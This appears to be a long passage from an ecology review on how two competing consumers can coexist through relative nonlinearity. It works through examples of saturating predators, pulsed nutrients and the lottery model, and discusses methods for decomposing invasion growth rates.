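In Koch's 1974 simulation, both predators had saturating responses. Church, Dai and colleagues (2025) analyzed such a pair in *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators*. Both species have a maximum birth rate of 1. Species 1 has a half-saturation constant of 10 and a death rate of 0.8, so its growth rate is R/(R + 10) − 0.8. Species 2 has a half-saturation constant of 41 and a death rate of 0.5, so its growth rate is R/(R + 41) − 0.5. The prey equation has the same form as before, with r = 1, and each unit of prey eaten produces one unit of predator. The R* values are 40 for species 1 and 41 for species 2.

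| Prey level | Growth rate of species 1 | Growth rate of species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| 20 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.006 |
| 60 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 80 | +0.09 | +0.16 |

The difference between the two birth rates is 31R/[(R + 10)(R + 41)]. Species 1 grows faster only when this exceeds 0.3, the difference between the death rates, which happens at prey levels between about 9.6 and 42.7. Species 2 does better below and above this range, because it dies more slowly when prey are scarce and its growth levels off later when they are plentiful. Species 1 wins if the prey hold steady, but large swings take prey levels outside the range where it grows faster.

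Each predator, when alone with the prey, causes cycles if K > 2R* + a. This threshold is 2 × 40 + 10 = 90 for species 1 and 2 × 41 + 41 = 123 for species 2. *Hybrid Bifurcations* (2023), a mathematical study of the same model, notes that when a lone predator's equilibrium with the prey is unstable, every starting point other than that equilibrium leads to the same cycle. Each resident therefore has one cycle over which to average the invader's growth.

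The outcome depends on the carrying capacity:

| Carrying capacity | Prey with species 1 alone | Prey with species 2 alone | Species 2 when rare | Species 1 when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 90 | Steady | Steady | Declines | Grows | Species 1 wins |
| 90 to 93.05 | Cycle | Steady | Declines | Grows | Species 1 wins |
| 93.05 to 123 | Cycle | Steady | Grows | Grows | Both persist |
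| 123 to 126.31 | Cycle | Cycle | Grows | Grows | Both persist |
| Above 126.31 | Cycle | Cycle | Grows | Declines | Species 2 wins |

Enrichment alone can therefore change the winner from species 1 to species 2, with both surviving at intermediate levels. In Armstrong and McGehee's pair, enrichment never excludes the gleaner, because the opportunist never causes cycles and so always leaves the prey at a steady level on which the gleaner can live.

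For two saturating predators, the mean prey level is no longer enough to tell whether an invader will grow. Species 2's growth rate is 0.5 − 41/(R + 41), so it can invade only if 1/(R + 41), averaged over species 1's cycle, is less than 1/82. Species 1 can invade only if 1/(R + 10), averaged over species 2's cycle, is less than 1/50.

Suppose, for example, that the prey spend half their time at each of two levels. If the levels are 35 and 46.3, species 1 breaks even and species 2 declines at a rate of 0.005. If they are 30 and 56.7, species 1 still breaks even, but species 2 grows at 0.001. Swings of almost the same size are also enough to exclude species 1 when species 2 is the resident. At levels of 30 and 56.0, species 2 breaks even and species 1 declines at 0.0007.

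This explains why the range of coexistence begins about 3 units above the point where species 1 starts to cause cycles, and ends about 3 units above the point where species 2 does. The range is 33.3 units wide, close to the 33 units between the two starting points. Of those 33 units, 31 come from the difference in half-saturation constants and only 2 from the difference in R*. The half-saturation constants also determine how the curves differ in relative curvature, so the predator whose growth suffers more from fluctuations also starts to cause them in poorer environments than the other does.

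### What the computer-assisted proof established

Simulations had suggested since the 1970s that two saturating predators could coexist in a repeating cycle. In 1977, McGehee and Armstrong proved that coexistence was possible, but they did not identify a cycle. They began with two identical predators that had linear responses and altered the model slightly in five steps, until they could trap the three species' densities in a region shaped like a solid ring. They expected the ring to usually contain a regular cycle that attracts nearby densities, but they did not know whether equations of this form could have such a cycle.

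In 1981 Butler and Waltman studied the two extreme cases, in which one predator cycles with the prey and the other is nearly absent. They showed that cycles with both predators branch off from these single-predator cycles, but they could not show that the branches connect or that the cycles along them are stable. Later proofs of coexistence required special conditions, such as prey that multiply very fast or predators with almost identical traits.

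For the parameters above, Church and colleagues proved that a continuous family of cycles with all three species present links the two single-predator cycles. The family begins at a carrying capacity of about 93.0545, where species 2 first appears, and ends at about 126.3145, where species 1 disappears. Every cycle in between is stable, meaning the densities return to it after a small disturbance.

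The proof starts from a numerical approximation of the cycles as sums of waves, with coefficients that vary smoothly with the carrying capacity. The researchers then constructed a procedure that corrects any guess close to this approximation, and proved that it always brings two such guesses closer together. By a standard theorem, exactly one nearby guess needs no correction. This guess is the true solution, and it lies within 10⁻¹⁰ of the approximation.

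A computer checked the necessary inequalities with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. A similar calculation established stability by showing that small disturbances shrink throughout the range.

The ends of the range needed special treatment. At about 93.05, the cycle with both predators merges with the cycle of species 1 alone, so the correction procedure would have two solutions in the same place. Church and colleagues avoided this by describing each predator's density as a size multiplied by a shape. The shape remains well defined when the size reaches zero, so they could follow the cycle through the point where a predator disappears.

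The theorem applies to one set of parameters, and the cycle's stability against small disturbances does not imply that every mixture of the two predators ends up on it. The predators' R* values also differ by only 2.5%, so the example isn't evidence that cycles can offset a large competitive disadvantage.

Other simulations by Church and colleagues suggest that the two species can coexist. When the half-saturation constant of species 1 is 4 instead of 10, its R* falls to 16, compared with 41 for species 2, and both species still persist. The densities then appear to fluctuate chaotically instead of repeating. When the constant is 6, the regular cycle seems to lose its stability over part of the range and give way to one that takes twice as long to repeat. The researchers have not proved these results.

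### When mutual invasibility is a reliable test

In Church and colleagues' example, mutual invasibility correctly predicts coexistence. Stable coexistence begins where species 2's invasion growth rate becomes positive and ends where species 1's becomes negative.

According to Johnson and Hastings, mutual invasibility is sufficient for coexistence between two competitors if each one's per capita growth rate always falls as population size increases. This condition excludes species that help each other and communities with more than one stable state. Predators that share a cycling prey population do not fit it neatly, because their growth depends on current prey numbers, and the same number of predators may face abundant prey at one point in the cycle and almost none at another.

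Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) proved a more general result in *Permanence via invasion graphs*. They define coexistence strictly, as permanence, which means that from any starting point with all species present, every species eventually stays above some fixed minimum density. The signs of the invasion growth rates are enough to establish permanence if two conditions hold. First, no series of invasions may lead back to the community it started from, as one does in rock-paper-scissors competition. Second, for any given set of residents, each invader's growth rate must have the same sign whichever long-run pattern the residents follow.

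Hofbauer and Schreiber point out that the model of two predators and one prey can violate the condition on signs. In Armstrong and McGehee's example, the gleaner and its prey can in the long run either cycle or stay at an unstable balance of 100 prey, where they would remain only if nothing disturbed them. The opportunist grows over the cycle but declines at the balance.

As a result, the two predators do not meet the strict definition of coexistence. If the gleaner and prey start in exactly the right proportions, they approach the balance point and the opportunist dies out. Johnson and Hastings note that permanence requires an equilibrium with every species at a positive density, and two predators with different R* values have no such equilibrium.

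This exception matters little in practice because the starting points that lead to extinction form only a thin curve among all possible combinations of the three densities, and any small disturbance moves the system off that curve. Random changes in the environment should also keep the residents from staying at an unstable balance. Hofbauer and Schreiber suggest that, in models with such randomness, the signs of the invasion growth rates would again be enough to test for coexistence if no series of invasions forms a loop.

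Armstrong and McGehee describe a more troubling possibility. The opportunist might invade the gleaner's cycle but then decline, leaving the gleaner and prey near their balance point. The prey would begin to cycle again, the opportunist would recover, and the sequence would repeat, with the opportunist coming closer to extinction each time even though both invasion growth rates were positive. They did not construct a system that behaves like this, and they called the argument imprecise, but it is still a good reason to simulate all the species together after calculating the invasion growth rates.

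A more likely mistake is to measure the invader's growth under the wrong conditions. If ecologists tested species 2 at species 1's R* of 40, they would find a slow decline at every carrying capacity and wrongly conclude that it could never invade. Testing it over only part of a cycle can also mislead, because its growth rate is −0.17 at 20 prey and +0.16 at 80. The invader's growth rate has to be averaged over whole cycles, after the resident has settled into its normal cycle.

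Other common tests can be worse. Ecologists have often looked for a stable equilibrium with all species present, but this test would reject every case in this section. They have also treated species that live in the same place as coexisting, although one may be disappearing slowly or surviving only through migration. At 40 prey, species 2 would take about 112 units of time to lose half its numbers, so a brief survey could easily mistake exclusion for coexistence.

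Slow growth also makes the invasion growth rate hard to measure if the environment is changing. Johnson and Hastings describe a maple whose rate might take 500,000 years to settle, by which time any model of its present environment would be useless. Slow changes such as climate warming are less of a problem for phytoplankton, which can invade within a couple of years. For predators that share a cycling prey population, ecologists should watch the prey's carrying capacity in particular. In Church and colleagues' example, both predators persist when it is 120, but species 1 goes extinct when it is 130. If it rose that much during a study, a measurement made at the start would no longer predict which species persist.

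## Testing coexistence when the fluctuations come from outside

Seasons, storms and floods can make a resource fluctuate even if its consumers never cause it to cycle. Ecologists still test for coexistence with invasion growth rates, but they have to expose each resident to the same outside conditions and average the invader's growth over whole seasons, or over a long record if the weather is irregular. They also need to measure the resource under each resident, because the amount left in the soil or water can vary much more under one than under the other, even when the rain or nutrient inflow is the same.

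### Fluctuating supply and fluctuating growth rates

Johnson and Hastings distinguish a fluctuating resource supply, as when a river washes nutrients into a lake each spring, from random variation in the birth and death rates of the resource or its consumers, as when a cold spell slows the reproduction of prey. They argue that a gleaner and an opportunist can coexist under a fluctuating supply, because the gleaner then makes the resource vary more, but not under random variation in rates, because the gleaner then makes the resource vary less.

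The gleaner and opportunist from the earlier examples have births of R/(R + 10) and 0.02R per individual, and both have a death rate of 0.7. Suppose the supply of the resource grows at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time for a long time, then shrinks at the same rate for equally long. A resident that uses nearly all of the supply must grow and shrink at the same rate as the supply, apart from a short adjustment each time the supply changes direction. Its births must therefore be 0.9 per individual while the supply grows and 0.5 while it shrinks, and the resource must be at the level that produces those births.

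| Resident | Resource while supply grows | Resource while supply shrinks | Average growth of the other species when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleaner | 90 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Opportunist | 45 | 25 | +0.07 |

Both species can invade. The swings are four times as wide under the gleaner because its growth curve is nearly flat at its R*, so it needs a large surplus of food to raise its births by 0.2. The opportunist's births respond more strongly to a surplus, and its growing population soon uses it up.

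The gleaner's curve isn't always the shallower of the two at the species' own R* values, although Johnson and Hastings write that it necessarily is. If the death rate in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the gleaner's R* falls on the steep part of its curve. The resource then varies only from 1.1 to 10 under the gleaner, compared with 5 to 25 under the opportunist, and the opportunist can't invade. So researchers who know that the supply fluctuates still have to check the two slopes or, better, measure the resource under each resident.

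Random variation in rates, by contrast, affects the resource in proportion to how much of it is present. A cold spell that kills a tenth of a prey population removes 10 prey from a population of 100 but only 2 from a population of 20. A resident gleaner therefore steadies the resource by keeping it scarce.

Suppose the resource spends half its time a certain percentage above its mean and half the same percentage below it, whichever species is resident. The opportunist, with its death rate of 0.7, brings the mean to 35 regardless of the size of the swings. The gleaner also needs a mean of 35 when the swings are 65% of the mean. With smaller swings it can live on less and excludes the opportunist, and with larger swings it needs more and is excluded. Changing the size of the swings can therefore change the winner, but no range of sizes lets both species persist.

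Johnson and Hastings think this case may be common in nature. They cite Taylor's law, which says that populations with a higher average size also tend to vary more. The law would apply to any resource that is itself a living population. But their argument that variation rises with the mean relies on an approximation for small fluctuations, so it is less reliable when the weather causes large ones.

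The classification also extends to differences between places. A gleaner and an opportunist can coexist if some patches receive more of the resource than others, but not if the patches differ only in the resource's per capita birth or death rates. Coexistence is easiest when the consumers' offspring disperse widely. If offspring stay where they were born, consumers build up in the rich patches and reduce the differences between patches that the opportunist depends on.

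### Pulses of resource

Models of seasonal supply go back at least to Stewart and Levin (1973). Johnson and Hastings cite Hsu (1980) and Smith (1981) for the result that a gleaner tends to increase variation when the supply fluctuates.

The reason is easiest to see when the resource arrives in pulses. Suppose a fixed amount of nutrient enters a pond at the start of each season. Algae multiply until the nutrient is gone, and a flood then washes out the same fraction of every species. If the flood leaves one cell in sixteen, the resident has to double four times each season to maintain its numbers. A population uses nutrient in proportion to its growth, so the first three doublings use just under half of the pulse and the last uses the rest. This holds for either species, provided both make the same number of cells per unit of nutrient.

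Now suppose that the opportunist grows 25% faster than the gleaner while more than half the pulse is left, and half as fast as the gleaner afterward. A resident gleaner doubles about 3.1 times in the first part of the season and 0.9 times in the second, or 4 times in total. In the same season, a rare opportunist doubles 3.9 times and then 0.5 times, or about 4.3 times in total, so it increases from year to year. When the opportunist is resident, a rare gleaner doubles 2.5 times and then 1.8 times, which is also about 4.3 in total, so it increases too.

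Each species, when common, shortens the time spent in the conditions where it does best. A resident gleaner uses up the first half of the pulse slowly, which gives the opportunist more time at high nutrient levels, while a resident opportunist is slow to use up the second half, when the gleaner grows twice as fast as the opportunist.

The outcome depends on how severe the floods are:

| Share of cells left by the flood | Doublings needed | Rare opportunist's doublings | Rare gleaner's doublings | Outcome |
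|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Gleaner wins |
| 1 in 16 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Both persist |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 11.8 | 9.2 | Opportunist wins |

After a severe flood, the survivors grow in plentiful nutrient for nearly the whole season, and the gleaner has too little time at the end to catch up. This pattern resembles the intermediate disturbance hypothesis, which predicts that more species coexist under moderate disturbance than under very weak or very strong disturbance. *The intermediate disturbance hypothesis* analyzes three models and concludes that the coexistence comes from at least two distinct mechanisms, the storage effect and relative nonlinearity.

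### Why the length of the period matters

In *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models*, Burkart, Willeke and Frey (2023) studied a gleaner and an opportunist whose resource switches between a high and a low level. They varied the length of each cycle and the fraction of it spent at the high level.

When the cycles are much shorter than the time the populations need to grow, neither species' numbers change much within a cycle. The resource therefore swings by the same amount whichever species is common, and one species wins. Burkart and colleagues show that a version of the R* rule still predicts the winner if each species' growth is averaged over the cycle.

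For example, suppose the birth rate is R/(R + 10) for the gleaner and 1.5R/(R + 41) for the opportunist, where R is the amount of unused resource, and both have a death rate of 0.7. With a constant supply, their R* values are 23.3 and 35.9, so the gleaner wins. If the resource is absent for a fifth of each short cycle, each species has to make up for its losses in the remaining four fifths. The gleaner needs 70 units of resource to do this and the opportunist needs 57, so the opportunist wins. The winner changes when the resource is present about 83% of the time, and both can persist only at exactly that value.

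Very long cycles with some resource in the lean phase favor the gleaner, because the populations have time to settle at each resource level and the gleaner has the advantage once they settle, even at the high level. The same happens in the earlier example of a growing and shrinking supply. If the supply changes at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the resource alternates between 40 and 15 under the gleaner, and a rare opportunist declines at a rate of 0.15.

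Between these extremes, Burkart and colleagues found a range of cycle lengths in which each species could invade the other. The range was widest when the lean phase still had some resource. When it had none, the species coexisted only in a narrow range. In one set of simulations with no resource in the lean phase, the gleaner won when the resource was present 75% of the time, the opportunist won at 61%, and both persisted at about 64%.

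By the definitions used here, coexistence in Burkart and colleagues' model is due to relative nonlinearity, because both species respond only to the amount of unused resource and have no separate preferences for different environmental conditions. Burkart and colleagues relate their result to the storage effect.

Abrams (2004), in *When does periodic variation in resource growth allow robust coexistence*, asked how different two consumers can be and still coexist when the growth rate of their resource varies periodically. One consumer had a linear response and the other a nonlinear one. In most cases, they coexisted over a wider range of conditions when the period was much longer than the consumers' minimum doubling time. This need not conflict with the gleaner's advantage in very long cycles. Consumers double at their fastest only when food is unlimited. Near equilibrium they respond much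 more slowly, so a period can last many minimum doubling times and still be too short for the populations to settle.

In Abrams's model, coexistence was also usually easier when the linear consumer's population responded faster than the nonlinear consumer's. A fast response lets the linear consumer damp the fluctuations when it is common, as the feedback requires.

Consumers with very different responses were most likely to coexist if the resource was alive and the consumers were relatively inefficient at reducing it. Abrams thought these results helped explain why few experiments had demonstrated coexistence through relative nonlinearity. Many competition experiments use microbes and a dissolved nutrient, which is not alive and which microbes can reduce to very low levels. A living resource can also cycle because of the nonlinear consumer, and the seasons may strengthen or disrupt those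 cycles. Adding the two separate effects doesn't give the combined effect, so a test needs to include the real seasonal pattern and the real feedback together.

### Experiments with pulsed nutrients

Phytoplankton are convenient for testing these predictions because they multiply quickly and researchers can control when nutrients arrive. Grover published experiments in 1988 on two species of diatom (algae with glassy cell walls) competing in a variable environment, and continued this work into the 1990s. The competitors sometimes coexisted when the nutrient supply fluctuated. The theory predicts such mixed results because the outcome depends on the growth curves, the size of the pulses and the time between them.

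*Phytoplankton competition and resilience under fluctuating temperature* calls it well documented that fluctuations in nutrient supply and light help experimental phytoplankton populations coexist, citing five works on nutrient supply and two on light.

Coexistence under pulses is still weak evidence for relative nonlinearity in particular. Many algae store nutrients when a pulse arrives and live on them afterward, so their growth depends on past as well as present nutrient levels. Tozzi, in *Competition and succession of key marine phytoplankton functional groups*, simulated competition between diatoms, which store nutrients in an internal compartment, and coccolithophores, which lack one. Storage gave the diatoms an advantage when pulses came up to about a day apart, and laboratory experiments confirmed the simulations. An alga that stores nutrients could therefore do well under pulses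 without having the growth curve of an opportunist.

Abbott (1990), in *Applying Resource Based Competition Models to Variable Environments*, tested how well growth measurements predict competition under pulses. Abbott estimated each algal species' parameters by growing it alone, then compared the models' predictions with a competition experiment. One model used the Monod curve, in which growth depends on the nutrient in the water, and the other used the Droop equation, in which growth depends on the nutrient inside the cell. Both predicted the general outcome in five of seven treatments, but neither predicted the cell densities. A model may therefore predict the right winner for the wrong reason, and the test for coexistence also needs accurate densities because the resident's density determines how much the resource varies.

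### The lottery model

Ecologists have often studied random environmental variation with the lottery model, in which species compete for vacant sites instead of food. An adult keeps its site until it dies. Offspring of all species then fill the vacancies at random, so each species' share of the vacant sites equals its share of the offspring. Chesson and Warner introduced the model in 1981, and *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) describes it as a model of reef fish. Chesson notes that species need fluctuations over time to coexist stably in this model.

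The intensity of competition, defined as the number of offspring per vacant site, varies from year to year because the weather affects how many offspring the residents produce. *The relative importance of relative nonlinearity and the storage effect* (Yuan and Chesson, 2015) found that relative nonlinearity contributes substantially to coexistence only when the species' adult death rates differ greatly and the species with the higher death rate also has recruitment (the addition of new adults) that is more sensitive to the environment.

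Each condition corresponds to one of the two requirements for relative nonlinearity. The difference in death rates makes the growth curves bend differently. Suppose 20% of a long-lived species' adults die each year, compared with 60% of a short-lived species' adults. In a year of intense competition, a rare species may win almost no sites. The long-lived species then loses at most 20% of its numbers, but the short-lived species can lose 60%. Either species can increase greatly when competition is weak. The long-lived species therefore gains more from variation in competition and plays the role of the opportunist.

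The difference in sensitivity creates a feedback because the short-lived species, when resident, causes larger swings in competition, which favor its long-lived rival. If the short-lived species produces four times its typical number of offspring in good years and a quarter in bad years, competition for sites is 16 times as intense in a good year as in a bad one when it is resident. If the long-lived species' output only doubles and halves, competition varies fourfold when that species is resident.

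Suppose good and bad years are equally common and come at the same time for both species. In a constant environment, the long-lived species would win if each adult produced more than a third as many offspring as an adult of the short-lived species, and lose if it produced fewer. With the fluctuations, both persist if the long-lived species' typical output is between about 28% and 37% of its rival's. This range is fairly narrow, even with large differences in death rate and sensitivity.

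Under the usual approximation for small fluctuations, relative nonlinearity provides all of the stabilization in this example. If the two sensitivities are swapped, the species coexist over the same range, but relative nonlinearity then works against coexistence and the storage effect more than offsets it. Finding that both species have positive invasion growth rates would therefore not distinguish the two cases.

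### Random variation does not always prevent coexistence

Yuan and Chesson's result is compatible with Johnson and Hastings's argument that random variation in birth and death rates can't support two competitors, because that argument is about a gleaner and an opportunist that share a resource. In their case, the resource varies more when it is more abundant, and the gleaner keeps it scarce. In the lottery model, the amount of variation depends on how sensitive the resident's recruitment is, and the species that benefits from variation need not be the one that creates more of it. If both species were equally sensitive, competition would vary equally whichever species was resident, and relative nonlinearity would not stabilize coexistence in the lottery model either.

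A model of cooperation also shows why the feedback has to be worked out case by case. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026) examines cooperators, who help sustain a shared resource, and defectors, who deplete it. Without outside noise, the strategies and the resource can oscillate, with the resource repeatedly depleted. Random changes in resource availability can damp these oscillations and let both strategies persist, because births respond nonlinearly to payoffs. The noise can instead make coexistence less stable, depending on the payoffs and how the strategies affect the resource.

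### Chesson's judgment and the reply

Chesson concluded in 2000 that relative nonlinearity is best seen as modifying other mechanisms. The modification was mainly equalizing. When fluctuations reduce a dominant species' lead, a weaker stabilizing mechanism, such as a difference in diet, may be enough to keep the others in the community.

Johnson and Hastings limit this judgment to random variation in birth and death rates. They suspect that ecologists generalized too far from the lottery model and a similar model of annual plants. A single model in which the mechanism works alone is enough to refute the general claim, and they give two counterexamples, one with a fluctuating supply and one with consumer-driven cycles.

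Their reply does not show that the mechanism is often strong. Johnson and Hastings classify sources of variation by whether coexistence is possible, not by how much the species can differ and still coexist. Abrams's results indicate that this range of differences may be small for efficient consumers of a nonliving resource.

Results from the lottery model support part of Chesson's view. Yuan and Chesson (2009), in *Coexistence by recruitment variation*, reported that the storage effect was much stronger than relative nonlinearity in most cases, and that relative nonlinearity was the only stabilizing mechanism in just a narrow range of circumstances. By 2015 they put more weight on the exceptions, finding that relative nonlinearity can compensate for a weak storage effect when the species respond to the environment in much the same way. They considered it unjustified to ignore the mechanism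 altogether. In experiments and simulations with nectar yeasts, Letten (2018) found that relative nonlinearity could equal or exceed the storage effect.

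## Separating relative nonlinearity from other causes of coexistence

If both species in a pair have positive invasion growth rates, they can probably coexist, but the rates alone don't show why, as the lottery model with swapped sensitivities illustrated. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues stress this distinction in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025), a review that deals mainly with whether species can coexist rather than how.

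Ecologists split the invasion growth rate into parts, one for each possible cause of coexistence. Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *An Expanded Modern Coexistence Theory for Empirical Applications*, call this procedure "decompose and compare". Researchers break down the average growth rates of both the invader and the resident, then subtract each part of the resident's growth from the matching part of the invader's. The subtraction is needed because fluctuations lower the average growth of every species with a saturating response, so they benefit an invader only if they lower the resident's growth more.

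The parts of the resident's growth rate add up to zero, so researchers can multiply them all by the same number before subtracting them from the invader's parts, and the invasion growth rate stays the same. But the number affects how much of that rate researchers attribute to each cause, and ecologists disagree about how to choose it.

### A formula for two species on one resource

Near any resource level, a growth curve is roughly a straight line plus a small correction for its bend. If R* is the resident's R*, a species' growth rate at resource level R is approximately

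growth at R* + slope × (R − R*) + ½ × curvature × (R − R*)².

Averaging over time replaces R − R* with D, the amount by which the mean resource level exceeds R*. It replaces (R − R*)² with V, which is close to the variance of the resource when fluctuations are small. Writing s for slope and c for curvature, both measured at the resident's R*, the averages are:

- Resident: 0 = s₁D + ½c₁V
- Invader: r₂ = g₂ + s₂D + ½c₂V

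Here r₂ is the invasion growth rate and g₂ is the invader's growth rate when the resource stays at the resident's R*. The resident has no such term because its growth rate at its own R* is zero.

Multiplying the resident's equation by s₂/s₁ and subtracting it from the invader's removes D:

r₂ = g₂ + ½[c₂ − (s₂/s₁)c₁]V.

The first term is the invader's growth without fluctuations, and the second is the contribution of relative nonlinearity. The second term is half the difference between the invader's curvature and the resident's adjusted curvature, multiplied by the resource's variance. It is zero if the two curves have the same ratio of curvature to slope or if the resource doesn't vary.

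Removing D also saves work because the formula uses only the two growth curves and the variance, not the mean resource level, which depends on the resident's whole cycle and is often hard to derive.

### Applying the formula to two predators

Church and colleagues' two predators have growth rates of R/(R + 10) − 0.8 and R/(R + 41) − 0.5, and R* values of 40 and 41. When species 1 is the resident, the formula needs these values at 40 prey:

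| At 40 prey | Species 1 (resident) | Species 2 (invader) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0 | −0.00617 |
| Slope | 0.00400 | 0.00625 |
| Curvature | −0.000160 | −0.000154 |

The curvatures are almost equal, but species 2's curve is 1.56 times as steep. Multiplying species 1's curvature by 1.56 gives −0.000250, and half the difference between the two curvatures is then 0.0000478. The invasion growth rate of species 2 is

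r₂ = −0.00617 + 0.0000478V.

It becomes positive when V exceeds 129, or a standard deviation of about 11.4 prey. The resident's equation gives D = 0.02V, so the mean at that point is about 2.6 above 40, or 42.6.

When species 2 is the resident, the same steps at 41 prey give

r₁ = 0.00392 − 0.0000285V.

Species 1 cannot invade when V exceeds about 138, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.7. Both predators persist if species 1's cycles are larger than the first threshold and species 2's are smaller than the second.

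Relative nonlinearity never helps species 1 directly. It has no effect on species 1's growth when species 2 holds the prey steady, and reduces that growth when species 2 causes cycles. Species 1 invades because it has a lower R*. Relative nonlinearity still stabilizes the pair if species 2 gains more from it when rare than species 1 loses when rare, which requires larger prey cycles when species 1 is the resident than when species 2 is.

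Barabás and colleagues use a slightly different version. They expand each curve around that species' own R* and divide the invasion growth rate by the invader's slope, which gives a result in units of resource. For this pair, the result is −1 + 0.0078V for species 2 and 1 − 0.0078V for species 1, where the constant 1 is the difference in R*. If V is 400 under species 1 and zero under species 2, relative nonlinearity adds 3.1 for species 2 and nothing for species 1, so its stabilizing effect, averaged over the two species, is 1.6. If V is 400 under both, species 2's gain and species 1's loss cancel, and the stabilizing effect is zero.

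Both thresholds are 11.3 in this version. Barabás and colleagues' general formula needs a factor of one half, which is missing there but present in their worked example. Without it, the threshold would be 8.

### How good the approximation is

The formula assumes small fluctuations, so it has to be compared with the exact result. Church and colleagues found that both predators persist at carrying capacities between 93.05 and 126.31. The formula contains no carrying capacity, K, but the prey's variance over a lone predator's cycle in this model is exactly

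(mean − R*) × (K − mean).

This follows from the predator and prey equations, because both populations end each cycle where they began. At the two ends of the window, both predators also have an average growth rate of zero. Together, these conditions give a standard deviation of about 11.5 at the lower end and 11.8 at the upper end, so the approximate thresholds of 11.4 and 11.7 are accurate to within about 0.1.

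The accuracy depends on how the resource varies. If the resource jumps between two levels and spends half its time at each, the exact threshold is 11.9. This threshold is the same whichever species is resident, because only one size of swing lets both species break even.

Larger errors are possible even in simple models. *Methods for calculating coexistence mechanisms* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) gives a three-species example in which one consumer's approximate invasion growth rate was 0.073, while the exact rate was 0.054.

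In a second paper, *Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments* (2022), Johnson and Hastings explain when the approximation is still useful. It is quick to calculate, which helps when researchers must repeat the analysis for thousands of plausible parameter values, and it sometimes gives a formula that shows why a mechanism is strong or weak. An exact partition rarely gives a simple formula, but its parts always add up to the invasion growth rate.

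### Splitting growth rates by simulation

An exact partition usually requires a simulation. Researchers run a model with one species rare and the other established, and record the resource level and environmental conditions at short intervals. They then put altered versions of this record into each species' growth equation. For example, replacing the varying resource level with its mean shows how much the variation changes average growth.

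Ellner, Snyder and Adler (2016) developed the approach for the storage effect in *How to quantify the temporal storage effect using simulations instead of math*. They randomly shuffled the environmental record so that good conditions no longer tended to coincide with strong competition, then recalculated both growth rates.

In one simulation of the lottery model, a rare species with lower average fecundity grew at 0.031, while the resident's growth rate was zero. Shuffling removed the link between good conditions and strong competition, and the rates rose to 0.082 for the invader and 0.114 for the resident. The link had therefore lowered the invader's growth rate by 0.051 and the resident's by 0.114. The difference, about 0.06, is the storage effect. Without it, the invader's growth rate would have been about −0.03.

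The 2018 method extends this to other mechanisms. For a resource and an environmental condition such as temperature, the researchers calculate growth with:

- both held at their averages
- only the resource varying
- only the temperature varying
- both varying, but shuffled so that they are unrelated
- both varying as recorded

Suppose two species have a per-individual birth rate of T × R/(R + 10), where T depends on temperature and R is the resource level, which alternates between 10 and 70. For the resident, T is 1.2 when R is 10 and 0.8 when R is 70, because the resident uses up the resource when conditions suit it. The invader prefers the opposite season, so its T is 0.8 when R is 10 and 1.2 when R is 70. Both species have a death rate of 0.65.

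| Part of the average birth rate | Resident | Invader | Invader minus resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource and temperature at their averages | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0 |
| Effect of the varying resource | −0.1125 | −0.1125 | 0 |
| Effect of the varying temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra effect when both vary independently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the link between them | −0.0375 | +0.0375 | +0.0750 |
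| Total | 0.6500 | 0.7250 | +0.0750 |

Relative nonlinearity contributes nothing because the two growth curves are identical, even though both bend and the resource varies a great deal. The invader's growth rate of 0.075 comes entirely from the storage effect.

### What to do with interaction terms

The fourth row of the table is an interaction term, the effect of the resource and temperature varying together beyond the sum of their separate effects. It is zero here because temperature multiplies births by the same factor at every resource level. If temperature also changed the half-saturation constant, resource fluctuations would reduce a species' average growth rate more at some temperatures than at others, and the term would usually not be zero.

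The small-fluctuation formulas leave out these interaction terms. Ellner and colleagues report them separately, which is better than adding them to relative nonlinearity or the storage effect, because an interaction between two fluctuations can't be attributed to either one alone. Three varying factors have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, so it helps to include only factors that matter to the question.

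Interaction terms also change the effect of removing a mechanism. Holding the resource at its mean removes both the direct effect of its variation and every interaction involving that variation. If the direct effect is +0.05 and the only interaction is −0.04, steadying the resource would lower the invader's growth by only 0.01. A researcher who looked only at the direct effect would overestimate how much the invader depends on the fluctuations.

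### Why the resident's numbers stay fixed

When researchers switch off a fluctuation in these calculations, they don't let the resident population adjust. Ellner and colleagues explain that in a real experiment at constant temperature, each species' abundance would change, and so would the competition it causes. The result would combine the direct effect of temperature variation with the effects of these later changes.

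For relative nonlinearity, however, the rise in the mean resource level, one of the later changes, is part of the mechanism. Ellner and colleagues allow for this with an optional second simulation, run under constant conditions, to separate the growth that would occur without fluctuations from the effect of the change in the mean.

In Church and colleagues' pair, for example, species 2 grows at 0.0014 when the prey alternate between 30 and 56.7 under species 1, but declines at 0.0062 when the prey stay at 40. The fluctuations therefore add about 0.0075 to species 2's growth rate, through the combined effects of a higher mean (43.3) and variation around it.

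### The dispute over scaling factors

Researchers multiply the resident's parts by a scaling factor before subtracting them. In the two-species formula, this factor is the ratio of the slopes, s₂/s₁. Ellner and colleagues showed in 2016 how to estimate it from a simulation. For two species on one resource, this means plotting the invader's growth rate against the resident's as the resource changes, and measuring the curve's slope where the resident's growth rate is zero.

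Chesson introduced scaling factors in 1994 to remove the linear effects of competition, those that depend only on average resource levels. Once these effects are removed, any species that would lose under constant conditions can persist only through fluctuations. With several resources, the factors, one for each resident, must cancel the linear effects of every resource at once. Barabás and colleagues find the factors by solving one equation per resource, which works only if there are more species than resources.

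They also found that the solution can be extremely sensitive to measurement error. In an example with three species and two resources, two of the species responded to the resources in almost the same proportions. Changing one uptake rate from 1 to 1.001 gave the third species a calculated invasion growth rate of 500, while making the same change to a different uptake rate gave −499.5.

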